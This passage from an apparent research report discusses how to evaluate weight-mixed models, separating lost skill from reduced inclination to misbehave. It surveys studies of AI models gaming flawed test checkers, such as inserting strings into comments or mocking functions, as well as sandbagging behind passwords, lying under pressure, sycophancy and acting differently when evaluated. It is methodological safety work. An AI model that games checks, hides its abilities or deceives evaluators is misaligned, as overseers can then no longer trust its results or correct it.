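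When both rates fall, their sizes matter. Suppose the instructed rate drops from 80% to 40% and the ordinary rate from 20% to 10%. Both have halved, so lost skill alone could account for the change. If the ordinary rate drops to 2% instead, lost skill is a poor explanation, unless the exploits that the model used to choose are the very ones it can no longer carry out. (Fitting both conditions in one statistical model handles such cases more carefully.)

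The instructed rate can also fall because the model has become worse at following instructions, as happened with the Qwen3-4B mixtures around λ = 0.4. Testing the model on a harmless instruction of similar complexity, such as solving the task without loops, would reveal this. A model with safety training may refuse to cheat even when asked, so the prompt should say that the exploit is authorized.

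The ordinary condition should resemble real use, because models can recognize an evaluation and may behave differently when they do, as *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes. A diluted model might be worse at recognizing evaluations, which would change the rate measured in the ordinary condition even if its behavior with real users stayed the same. *Instrumental Choices* measures behavior related to power-seeking on seven tasks, first under ordinary circumstances and then with controlled pressure added. An evaluator could adapt such tasks to a λ sweep by adding an instructed condition that asks the agent to gain administrator access in the sandbox.

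### Two models with equal skill and different habits

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has compared the two conditions most clearly, although the comparison involved no mixed weights. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests whether the solution really works. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. A harder one is to alter the inputs from which the checker computes its expected outputs. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

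EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking with RL, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. Across many training variations, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were buggy but honest attempts at the task that a flawed checker had accepted.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. If the exploits a model uses unprompted are among those it finds on request, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the exploits it could find when it wasn't asked to hack, and Qwen used less than 15%.

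An evaluator who saw only the ordinary rates might have concluded that Qwen was far worse at hacking. But equal averages can come from different exploits, and GPT-OSS may just respond more to hints. EleutherAI suggests that Qwen's propensity to hack changes slowly, which would also explain the RL results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, cites 2026 experiments by the UK AI Security Institute in which RL taught GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 models to hack consistently. Results from a λ sweep on one model family may therefore not carry over to another.

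Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Exceptions included replacing a function with a mock version, which both models managed only after fine-tuning. Either they already had that skill and the instruction failed to draw it out, or fine-tuning taught it to them.

### Instructions, examples and repeated tries

A plain instruction is the weakest form of elicitation. The prompt that works best at λ = 1 may not work best at λ = 0.4, so the evaluator should try several prompts on each mixture. The evaluator can choose the prompt that scores highest on half of the tasks and report the model's score with that prompt on the other half, so that a prompt that did well by chance doesn't inflate the result.

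Worked examples in the prompt can help a mixture that is close to a raw pretrained model, because such models tend to continue a pattern more reliably than they follow a request. The examples must not teach the skill being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with translation from French. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is a fair test of its French, but giving it a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. Similarly, an example of the exploit under test would give that exploit away, so the examples should show other exploits. Examples also take up space in the context window, which limits their use in long agent tasks.

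An evaluator can also write the first words of the model's response, which is called prefilling. EleutherAI's follow-up, *reward hacking indicators*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B after a single step of fine-tuning, when the model used an exploit in only about 0.03% of attempts. Starting its reasoning with 100 words from a copy of the model fine-tuned on the exploits raised the rate to 18.6%. With 100 words that Claude had written for the same purpose, the rate was 0.9%. A failed prefill is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing. The successful prefill may also have supplied the idea for the exploit, since it came from a copy trained on those exploits.

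Repeated sampling finds skills that a model uses unreliably, as pass@64 did along the Qwen3 path, but it can miss rare ones. If a model fails 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At the first checkpoint, EleutherAI saw two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Four exploit types, generally more complicated ones, did not appear until well into training, but by the last checkpoint the model used them in 44% of attempts.

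Sampling settings can also change how often a model hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, a model trained on hacking examples and then with RL hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, and 85.0% at a temperature of 1, which allows more random choices. A model that had learned to hack through RL alone hacked at about the same rate under both settings.

Some successes found by sampling are accidents. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before each exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At one early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no such words for 62.5% of 56 exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits later. These early exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. When a model is told to exploit and succeeds, the success should be stronger evidence of capability if the model can explain why the exploit works.

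### Testing elicitation on skills hidden behind a password

Brief fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted. But when fine-tuning fails to bring out a skill, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model had it. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

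Recovery took little data. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject also tended to recover performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

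The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, which often got the answers wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Good demonstrations may not exist for an exploit that no evaluator knows how to carry out.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL, which needs only a way to score answers. It recovered most of the locked model's skill in programming and in critiquing code, but did worse in mathematics. The locked model had been imitating a weak model that was so bad at mathematics that RL had almost no correct answers to reinforce. RL would have the same problem with a diluted model that never happens to find an exploit.

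A password-locked model is an easier case than a diluted one because its skill is intact and only hidden when the password is missing, whereas dilution shrinks every weight change that RL made. The difficulty of unlocking also depends on how the lock was trained. In a toy experiment with very small models, those that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. A method that works on locked models may therefore still fail on diluted ones. An evaluator could nevertheless lock the RL model's exploit skill behind a password and check that the chosen method recovers it. If it doesn't, the method's failure on a diluted model is little evidence that the capability is gone.

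Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was, by teaching the skill it is supposed to reveal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid skills in some models and another team looked for them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration recovered the full performance of every model with a hidden skill.

But one of those models gained about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, while the password raised its score by only 13 points. Two models with no hidden capability gained about 10 points each on other tests. On tic-tac-toe, most models approached 100% because the opponent always made the same moves, so they only had to repeat a winning game.

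The base model can serve as a control. If it gains as much from the same demonstrations as the diluted model does, the diluted model's recovery isn't evidence that it kept any skill from RL. The fine-tuned copies should serve only to estimate capability, because training on exploits also changes disposition. In *Countdown-Code*, the model that had seen hacking demonstrations favored a different kind of hack than the model trained with RL alone did, so the demonstrations apparently taught a specific method as well as a tendency to cheat.

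Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model has to learn. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L_final is the finished model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits. Suppose a model starts out 2 bits per answer worse than it finishes. If it closes that gap within four examples, the EDL is at most about 8 bits. If it closes the gap steadily over 400 examples, the EDL is about 400 bits.

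If a diluted model needed 8 bits to regain an exploit and the base model needed 400, the diluted model would probably have kept most of the skill. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure on toy examples, and they warn that error drops early when a model learns the format of the answers, even though it hasn't gained a new capability. This would be a particular problem for mixtures close to a raw pretrained model.

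### How fully a model uses its abilities

Instructing a model to try assumes that it will then try hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested that assumption by comparing what models achieved on a task with what their measured abilities should have allowed. Their score for goal-directedness is

GD = (actual − random) / (best achievable with the measured capability − random)

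where each term is an average result on the task. A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than acting at random. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best. A score above 1 means that the evaluator underestimated its abilities.

In the simplest task, a model had three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, so Everitt and colleagues could record the typical errors it made when it had nothing else to do.

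They used this record to simulate the best achievable result. In each simulation, they took the true heights from a run, added errors drawn from the record, picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and noted those blocks' true heights. They averaged 10,000 simulations for each setting.

Three further tasks drew on more abilities. In the first, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The third combined everything, including the noisy measurements.

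Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

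The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could have achieved. Longer conversations don't explain most of the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks in one long conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task.

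To use the formula on diluted models, an evaluator would repeat both the full task and the subtasks at every λ. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15.0 cm and the best pair about 17.5 cm. The other numbers here are invented:

| Model | Actual | Best achievable | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL model | 16.8 cm | 17.4 cm | 0.75 |
| Diluted model that measures less accurately | 16.2 cm | 16.6 cm | 0.75 |
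| Diluted model that makes less effort | 16.2 cm | 17.4 cm | 0.50 |

Both diluted models build towers of the same height, but one has lost skill and the other uses less of the skill it has.

The same calculation could work for exploits, although Everitt and colleagues scored only goals that the prompt had set. A random agent almost never carries out an exploit, so the random term is close to zero and GD is roughly the ordinary exploit rate divided by the achievable rate. The subtasks might be finding the checker, identifying its flaw and writing code that triggers it. If a model succeeds at these 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, and the subtasks are independent, it could exploit 54% of tasks. An ordinary rate of 27% would then give a GD of 0.5.

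The formula becomes unreliable when a model has lost most of its skill. If a diluted model could reach 15.2 cm but reaches only 15.1 cm, its GD is 0.5, but an error of 0.1 cm in the actual height could move that anywhere from 0 to 1. It makes sense to report the actual and achievable results alongside GD, and to leave GD out where the achievable result is barely better than random.

A harder problem is that subtasks also take effort. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks take less motivation than long tasks. Suppose a diluted model measures a 7.5 cm block only once, even when measuring is its only job. Its typical error is 0.75 cm, but averaging nine readings would cut it to 0.25 cm. The simulation would treat the larger error as a limit on the model's ability, so a model that had merely become careless would score close to 1. The evaluator can guard against this by requiring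 nine readings in the subtask.

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps. Such runs were rare for the larger models but may be much more common for diluted models, and excluding them would hide part of the damage.

### Restoring competence to see whether misbehavior returns

Another approach is to restore the diluted model's lost competence and then repeat the ordinary condition. If misbehavior returns, dilution had mainly removed skill. If the instructed rate recovers but the ordinary rate stays low, dilution has probably weakened the inclination.

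Tools are the safer way to restore competence because they don't change the weights. For o3's trick, the tool could be a memory debugger. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly gives models simulated versions of dangerous tools and records whether the models use them, so the result depends less on whether the models could have built such tools themselves.

Giving a model a tool so that it can make a choice can also influence that choice. *PropensityBench* found that renaming tools could change behavior dramatically. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% misaligned tool use to 59.3%. The debugger should therefore have a neutral name and appear among other tools, and the RL model should get the same set of tools.

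Tools can't restore some skills, such as planning a long program, so the diluted model will need training in them. That training must not reward cheating. *Steering RL Training* compares its methods for preventing hacking with a model trained in an environment without the loophole, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains a non-hacking control model in a patched version of its hackable environment. A developer could train the diluted model in a patched environment until its honest success rate matched the RL model's, then test it in the original environment with the loophole open.

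Even honest training can change disposition. It rewards honest solutions, which may make the model more honest than it was after dilution. It also reduces the pressure to cheat, since the model fails less often. In the earlier invented example, if training doubled the diluted model's honest success rate from 40% to 80%, its choice rate would fall from 15% to 5%. The drop would look like a lasting change in disposition, although the model would be just as inclined to cheat when it failed. Testing on impossible tasks would avoid this problem.

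Training a model only on honest solutions can make it cheat more. The forum post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. A system prompt urged GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, and the model did so 28% of the time. The researchers then trained the model only on honest solutions (146 in total), including the reasoning that came with each one.

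The model hacked less after training on examples that kept the system prompt, but it hacked more, on new problems of the same kind, after training on the same examples without it. The reasoning in the examples probably caused this increase, since half of the examples mentioned the tests and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The effect depended on how often the model hacked before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on the examples without the prompt, though still more than after training with it.

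Training text can influence reward hacking even if it contains no attempts at a task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results in which training on documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to hack either increased or decreased hacking.

Honest solutions for a recovery test would be safer if they came from people or an unrelated model and left out the reasoning. The RL model would be a more convenient source, but its reasoning might carry some of its habits. The base model should go through the same training. If it also starts to cheat, the training has produced at least some of the misbehavior, and the return of misbehavior in the diluted model is weak evidence about what dilution removed.

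### Where skill and inclination overlap

All of these tests are open to the objection that persistence and planning are partly skills and partly inclinations, so a method that sorts every change into capability or disposition may force a choice that the facts don't support. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a 15-block tower, which fell partway through the task, and the models could then rebuild it or give up. A model that gives up may lack the inclination to continue or the ability to work out how another attempt could succeed.

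This report defines capability as what a model can do when it is trying, which settles some of these cases. The evaluator can use software to tell the diluted model to continue each time it stops. If the model then finishes the task, it was able to persist but not inclined to. If it repeats the same failed step, it has lost the ability to work out what went wrong. A model that improves only partly, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did with encouragement, remains hard to classify.

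A model's activations may help show whether it can still plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes. They could decode from its activations a rough map of its own position and the goal's, along with some of the moves it planned. Similar decoding could show whether a diluted agent failed to find a route to the administrator's password or found one and didn't use it. The decoder would need to be retrained at each λ because mixing changes the activations.

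Arghal and colleagues also found that the agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and that 75% of its wrong moves in that maze went toward the key. In a test of power-seeking, this might look like acquiring unneeded access, but it seems more like distraction.

Skill and inclination overlap much more if RL mainly makes a model use abilities it already had. On that view, a diluted model can still do everything its RL model could, and even its lost programming skill is a kind of change in tendency. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this view. The base models it tested already produced correct answers to the problems in question when given 128 or 1,024 attempts.

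*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average single-attempt success rate of 23.5%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from RL to a small number of tokens. They had the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 competition problems, and replaced its top token with that of its RL-trained version wherever the two differed. RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain.

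Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the improvement. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with tokens borrowed from the RL model solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the RL model's 61.4%. This doesn't show that the base model would have made the same choices unaided. Making the base model favor its own most probable answers didn't consistently improve its results on these problems.

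There is also good evidence that RL can add capability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 never fully solved in 128 attempts each. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the result can depend on model size. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL-trained version when both had enough attempts, but a 32-billion-parameter base model never did. Length of training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement was in formatting, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored format.

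Success after many attempts also overstates ability when guessing is easy. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. An exploit that takes many correct steps is much harder to find by luck.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RL mostly improves how a model chooses among solutions where the base model already succeeds, but may add new behavior near the edge of its competence. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, which comes mostly from mathematics and puzzles. If it is right, dilution would make a simple exploit less frequent but leave the model able to perform it, and could remove the ability to perform an elaborate exploit that the base model had never managed.

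Whether a very rare success counts as an ability depends on how many tries someone will have. Before the sweep, the evaluator should therefore decide how many attempts, which tools and how much fine-tuning to allow, and keep these the same for every mixture.

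## Counting misbehavior against the opportunities to misbehave

Once an evaluator has settled which attempts and tools count toward an ability, they can list the usable opportunities, which form the denominator of the choice rate. Nobody can directly observe that a model could have cheated and chose not to, so evaluators use a denominator that is easier to count. The choice of substitute can determine whether a diluted model looks better than its RL model.

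Attempted hacks are a better numerator than successful ones for measuring disposition, as long as the denominator contains only exploits that the model knows how to carry out. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming projects, separates the two. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it handed in work that clearly bypassed the checker. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 bypasses, so none earned any reward. Counting only successful hacks would therefore give GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same rate of zero, although GPT-5.5 handed in a bypass in 26% of its runs and Opus in 0.5%.

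### Four ways to fill the denominator

The simplest choice is to divide the number of hacks by the total number of runs. This gives the incident rate, which a developer needs to predict how many hacks users will see. But it measures disposition poorly, because it counts a run as a decision to behave even when the model stalled, missed the exploit or couldn't use it.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux system. xAI's Grok-4 Fast gamed the tests in 0 of its 400 tasks, but it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, and none of its 1,576 commands touched the folder that held the tests. Its rate over the runs in which it had read the tests was 0 out of 0, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have done if it had read them.

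Dividing by coherent runs excludes those in which the model produced nonsense or got stuck, but the remaining runs may not be typical. Suppose an RL model cheats on 10 of 100 short tasks and 50 of 100 long ones, for an overall rate of 30%. A diluted model is equally inclined to cheat on each type of task but breaks down on 80 of the long ones. It cheats on 10 short tasks and 10 of the remaining 20 long ones, so its rate over coherent runs is 20 out of 120, or 17%. The rate has nearly halved even though the model's inclination to cheat hasn't changed.

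A narrower denominator counts only the runs in which the model noticed the exploit. This excludes runs in which it overlooked the exploit, but the evaluator has to infer noticing from what the model writes, and a model probably mentions exploits more often when it uses them. Suppose a model notices 100 exploits and uses 40. If it mentions all 40 but only 30 of the 60 it declines, the evaluator will count 40 out of 70 and report 57% instead of 40%. A rate based only on noticed exploits also doesn't reflect any change in the model's tendency to look for them.

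The last candidate is the set of items the model can exploit when told to, as measured in the instructed condition. This set excludes exploits beyond the model's skill and doesn't depend on the ordinary runs. However, it can include exploits the model would never have noticed without the instruction, which makes the choice rate too low. Each model also gets its own set of items, which can hide a real change.

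### The same ratio from different choices

In a hypothetical test with 500 easy exploits and 500 hard ones, the RL model can use all of them. It chooses the easy ones at a rate of 0.6 and the hard ones at 0.2. The diluted model can use only the easy exploits and chooses them at a rate of 0.4.

| Items counted | RL model | Diluted model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 400/1,000 = 0.40 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
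| Those the model itself can exploit | 400/1,000 = 0.40 | 200/500 = 0.40 |
| Those both models can exploit | 300/500 = 0.60 | 200/500 = 0.40 |

Dilution cuts the misbehavior rate by half, leaves it unchanged or cuts it by a third, depending on the denominator. The middle row is the choice rate as defined. It doesn't show the change because only the RL model's average includes the hard exploits, which the RL model rarely chooses.

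If the model chose exploits at different rates, the same ratio would fall without any improvement in disposition. If the RL model chose the hard exploits at a rate of 0.6 and the easy ones at 0.2, and dilution removed only its ability to use the hard ones, the ratio would drop from 0.40 to 0.20, even though the model would still choose the easy ones at the same rate.

The remedy is to compare the two models only on items that both can exploit. In the original example, this comparison shows the drop from 0.6 to 0.4. It also shows that, of the 200 hacks that disappeared, the diluted model lost 100 because it could no longer use the hard exploits and 100 because it used the easy exploits less often, though it still could.

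To find the shared items, the evaluator tells both models to cheat on every item and keeps those on which both succeed, perhaps in at least five of ten attempts. The evaluator does this before the ordinary runs, because choosing items by what the models did in those runs would select for the behavior under study. However, any cutoff treats ability as all or nothing. An exploit that works nine times in ten for the RL model and five times in ten for the diluted model would count as shared, although the diluted model has less to gain from trying it.

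### What statisticians do about patients who die

Medical statisticians face the same problem. Suppose a trial compares two treatments by the patients' quality of life after a year, and one treatment keeps more patients alive. Its survivors then include frail patients who would have died under the other treatment, so their average quality of life may be lower even if the treatment harmed nobody. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that such a trial is comparing two different populations and may not show the treatment's effect on either.

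According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), Robins proposed in 1986 to estimate the treatment effect only among people who would survive under both treatments. Rubin and Frangakis later called such a group a principal stratum. Their method, principal stratification, divides people into four groups: those who would survive under both treatments, only the first, only the second, or neither. For a diluted model, "survival" means being able to exploit the item. The shared items correspond to people who would survive under both treatments, and the 500 hard exploits correspond to those who would survive under only one.

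Evaluators can find the shared set more easily than doctors can, because they can run both models on the same item. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) points out that each person receives only one treatment, so without strong assumptions nobody can tell which survivors would also have survived the other treatment. Evaluators need no assumptions about unseen outcomes, though some errors will remain if there are few attempts per item.

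Another approach in medicine combines death and quality of life in a single score. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that this measures a well-defined effect but mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. Similarly, the misbehavior rate over all runs measures a well-defined effect, but it mixes changes in how often the model gets an opportunity to misbehave with changes in how often it misbehaves when it has one.

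Results on the shared items don't show how the diluted model would behave on the rest of the test. *Weighting methods for truncation by death in cluster-randomized trials* (2024) describes the patients who would survive either way as a healthier subset, and the shared exploits will likewise tend to be the easy ones. In the example, nobody knows how often the diluted model would choose a hard exploit if it regained the skill. It might choose none of the 500 or all of them, so its rate over all 1,000 items could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70, a range that includes the RL model's 0.40. If its rate on hard exploits, with the skill restored, were also a third lower than the RL model's, the overall rate would be about 0.27, but the results on easy exploits don't justify that assumption. The only way to find out is to restore the lost skill with tools or honest practice, and even then the model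 being tested is slightly different.

The shared set also changes with λ. A mixture at λ = 0.8 may share many hard exploits with the RL model, while one at λ = 0.3 may share almost none. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty in long medical studies, where the group that would survive under either treatment can change between follow-ups. If the evaluator uses a new shared set for each mixture, the choice rate could change along the sweep only because the items changed. A single set of items that every mixture can exploit avoids this, but it will be smaller and easier than any of the separate sets.

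### Rates over coherent responses

The most careful published attempt to separate misbehavior from lost capability after training concerns emergent misalignment. This is when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. The work has to deal with models that training may have damaged, though none of it involves mixed weights.

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of emergent misalignment often use about 50 questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and that few check a broad range of abilities to see whether fine-tuning simply made the model less capable. When they rescored the same responses with different judge models and cutoffs, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

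In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. Judges rated 5.9% of its coherent responses misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological text. A rate of about 5% may therefore reflect only unusual training data. In a sweep of λ, the judge and the cutoffs should stay the same, since changing them could produce a larger difference than dilution does.

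*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, introduces a benchmark called EMERGE to meet these objections. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviors: abusive content; anti-human sentiment; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; other dangerous content; deception; discrimination; hallucination; and sycophancy. The team fine-tuned eight instruction-tuned models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data.

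Twelve of the datasets also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so neither the prompts nor the act of fine-tuning explains the increases in the other models. The equivalent control for dilution would be a second RL model trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed. If dilution changed this model's score as much as the hacking model's, the change would come from the mixing itself rather than the loss of a hacking habit.

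EMERGE measures misbehavior as a share of coherent responses. Two judge models score each response for coherence and for the behavior in question, and the benchmark discards those that score 50 or less out of 100 for coherence. Whether a refusal stays in the denominator depends on the behavior being measured. The benchmark keeps a refusal to help with a weapon because the model has behaved well, but excludes a refusal to answer a factual question because the model has given no answer that could be a hallucination.

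Some behaviors are common even before fine-tuning and have little room to grow. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each increase by the available headroom:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives Δ = 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%, while a rise from 5% to 25% gives only 0.21. The formula suits increases but not decreases, since a drop from 90% to 80% would give −1 and a drop from 20% to 10% would give −0.125. A study of dilution should therefore use the base model as the "before" model and compute Δ for each mixture, including the RL model.

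Domingues and colleagues measured capability separately with three tests covering science knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. They flag a result as possibly confounded if the average drops by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises. The table shows averages over all 13 datasets, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift (Δ) | Change in capability | Change in share of coherent responses |
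|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Two models lost more than five points on the capability tests. Ministral-3-14B also had the largest shift, and Domingues and colleagues accept that part of it may reflect lost capability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability but had only a moderate shift, so they conclude that lost capability alone can't explain the results. Gemma-3-12B supports this conclusion, since it had nearly the same shift as Gemma-3-4B but lost no capability. Still, these are only two models, and general tests of knowledge and mathematics may miss the particular skill that a behavior needs.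 Domingues and colleagues acknowledge this for hallucination and similar behaviors, where a wrong answer may just reflect lost knowledge.

EMERGE looks for damage that could be mistaken for an increase in misalignment. With a diluted model, the main worry is that damage could be mistaken for a decrease, so the flag should be triggered when capability and misbehavior both fall.

The last column shows why they warn about skewed subsets. Every model gave fewer coherent responses after fine-tuning, and where the drop is large, the misalignment rate describes a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 70 are coherent, and 14 of those are misaligned, for a rate of 20%. If the model would have behaved well in all 30 incoherent cases, the rate would be 14%, and if it would have misbehaved in all of them, 44%. A study of dilution could report this range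 at each λ. It could also apply the shared-items remedy by comparing the models only on prompts that both answer coherently.

EMERGE also shows why a single rate for all misbehavior is a poor summary. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20 between the two models. Dilution could likewise reduce one behavior and increase another without changing the total.

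### Opportunities that depend on what the model believes

Some misbehavior requires knowledge. For example, a model that believes a false statement isn't lying when it repeats it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to test honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of their 1,500 examples has a prompt that pressures the model to make a false claim, for instance by asking it to write a press statement. For most examples, they also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and they add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

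The main results nevertheless divide lies by all examples, including those where the model had no consistent belief. This favors weak models. Qwen2.5-0.5B lied in 15.4% of examples and Qwen2.5-72B in 49.2%, which makes the large model look more than three times as dishonest. But the small model was explicitly honest in only 15.9% of examples, and the large one in 23.2%. Among the examples in which the model either lied or was explicitly honest, the small model lied 49% of the time and the large one 68%. Most of the difference between them came from cases where the small model held no belief or evaded the question. (This second denominator has a flaw of its own, since evading a question can be a deliberate choice.)

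Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60 when all examples were included. The correlation weakened but stayed negative when they removed examples in which the model had no belief. A diluted model that has forgotten some facts would lie less in the main results for the same reason as the small Qwen model, so it should be compared with the undiluted model only on facts about which both have a consistent belief.

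Gupta and colleagues object that MASK relies on role-playing, which makes it hard to tell deception from following instructions. The same objection applies to a diluted model, which might lie less only because it is worse at staying in a role.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) present multiple-choice questions as a graded exam that shows how many points each option earns. An item is an opportunity for reward hacking if the model believes the option with the most points is wrong, and picking that option counts as a hack. They also record how often the model picks the same option when no points are shown, which gives a baseline for ordinary mistakes.

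This design is unusually well suited to diluted models because the hack only requires choosing a letter. The baseline without points accounts for much of the remaining difference in skill. Suppose the RL model picks the overvalued option 25% of the time with points and 5% without, while the diluted model picks it 25% and 15% of the time. The raw hacking rates are equal, but the points changed the RL model's choice in about 20% of cases and the diluted model's in only about 10%. As with MASK, both models should face the same questions and know the answers. The design can't show whether a model would look for a loophole it hadn't been shown.

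The sycophancy test in the same work follows the same principle. The model answers a question, the user insists on a different option, and the sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. Questions the model first got wrong are excluded because it had no correct answer to abandon.

### Opportunities to seek power

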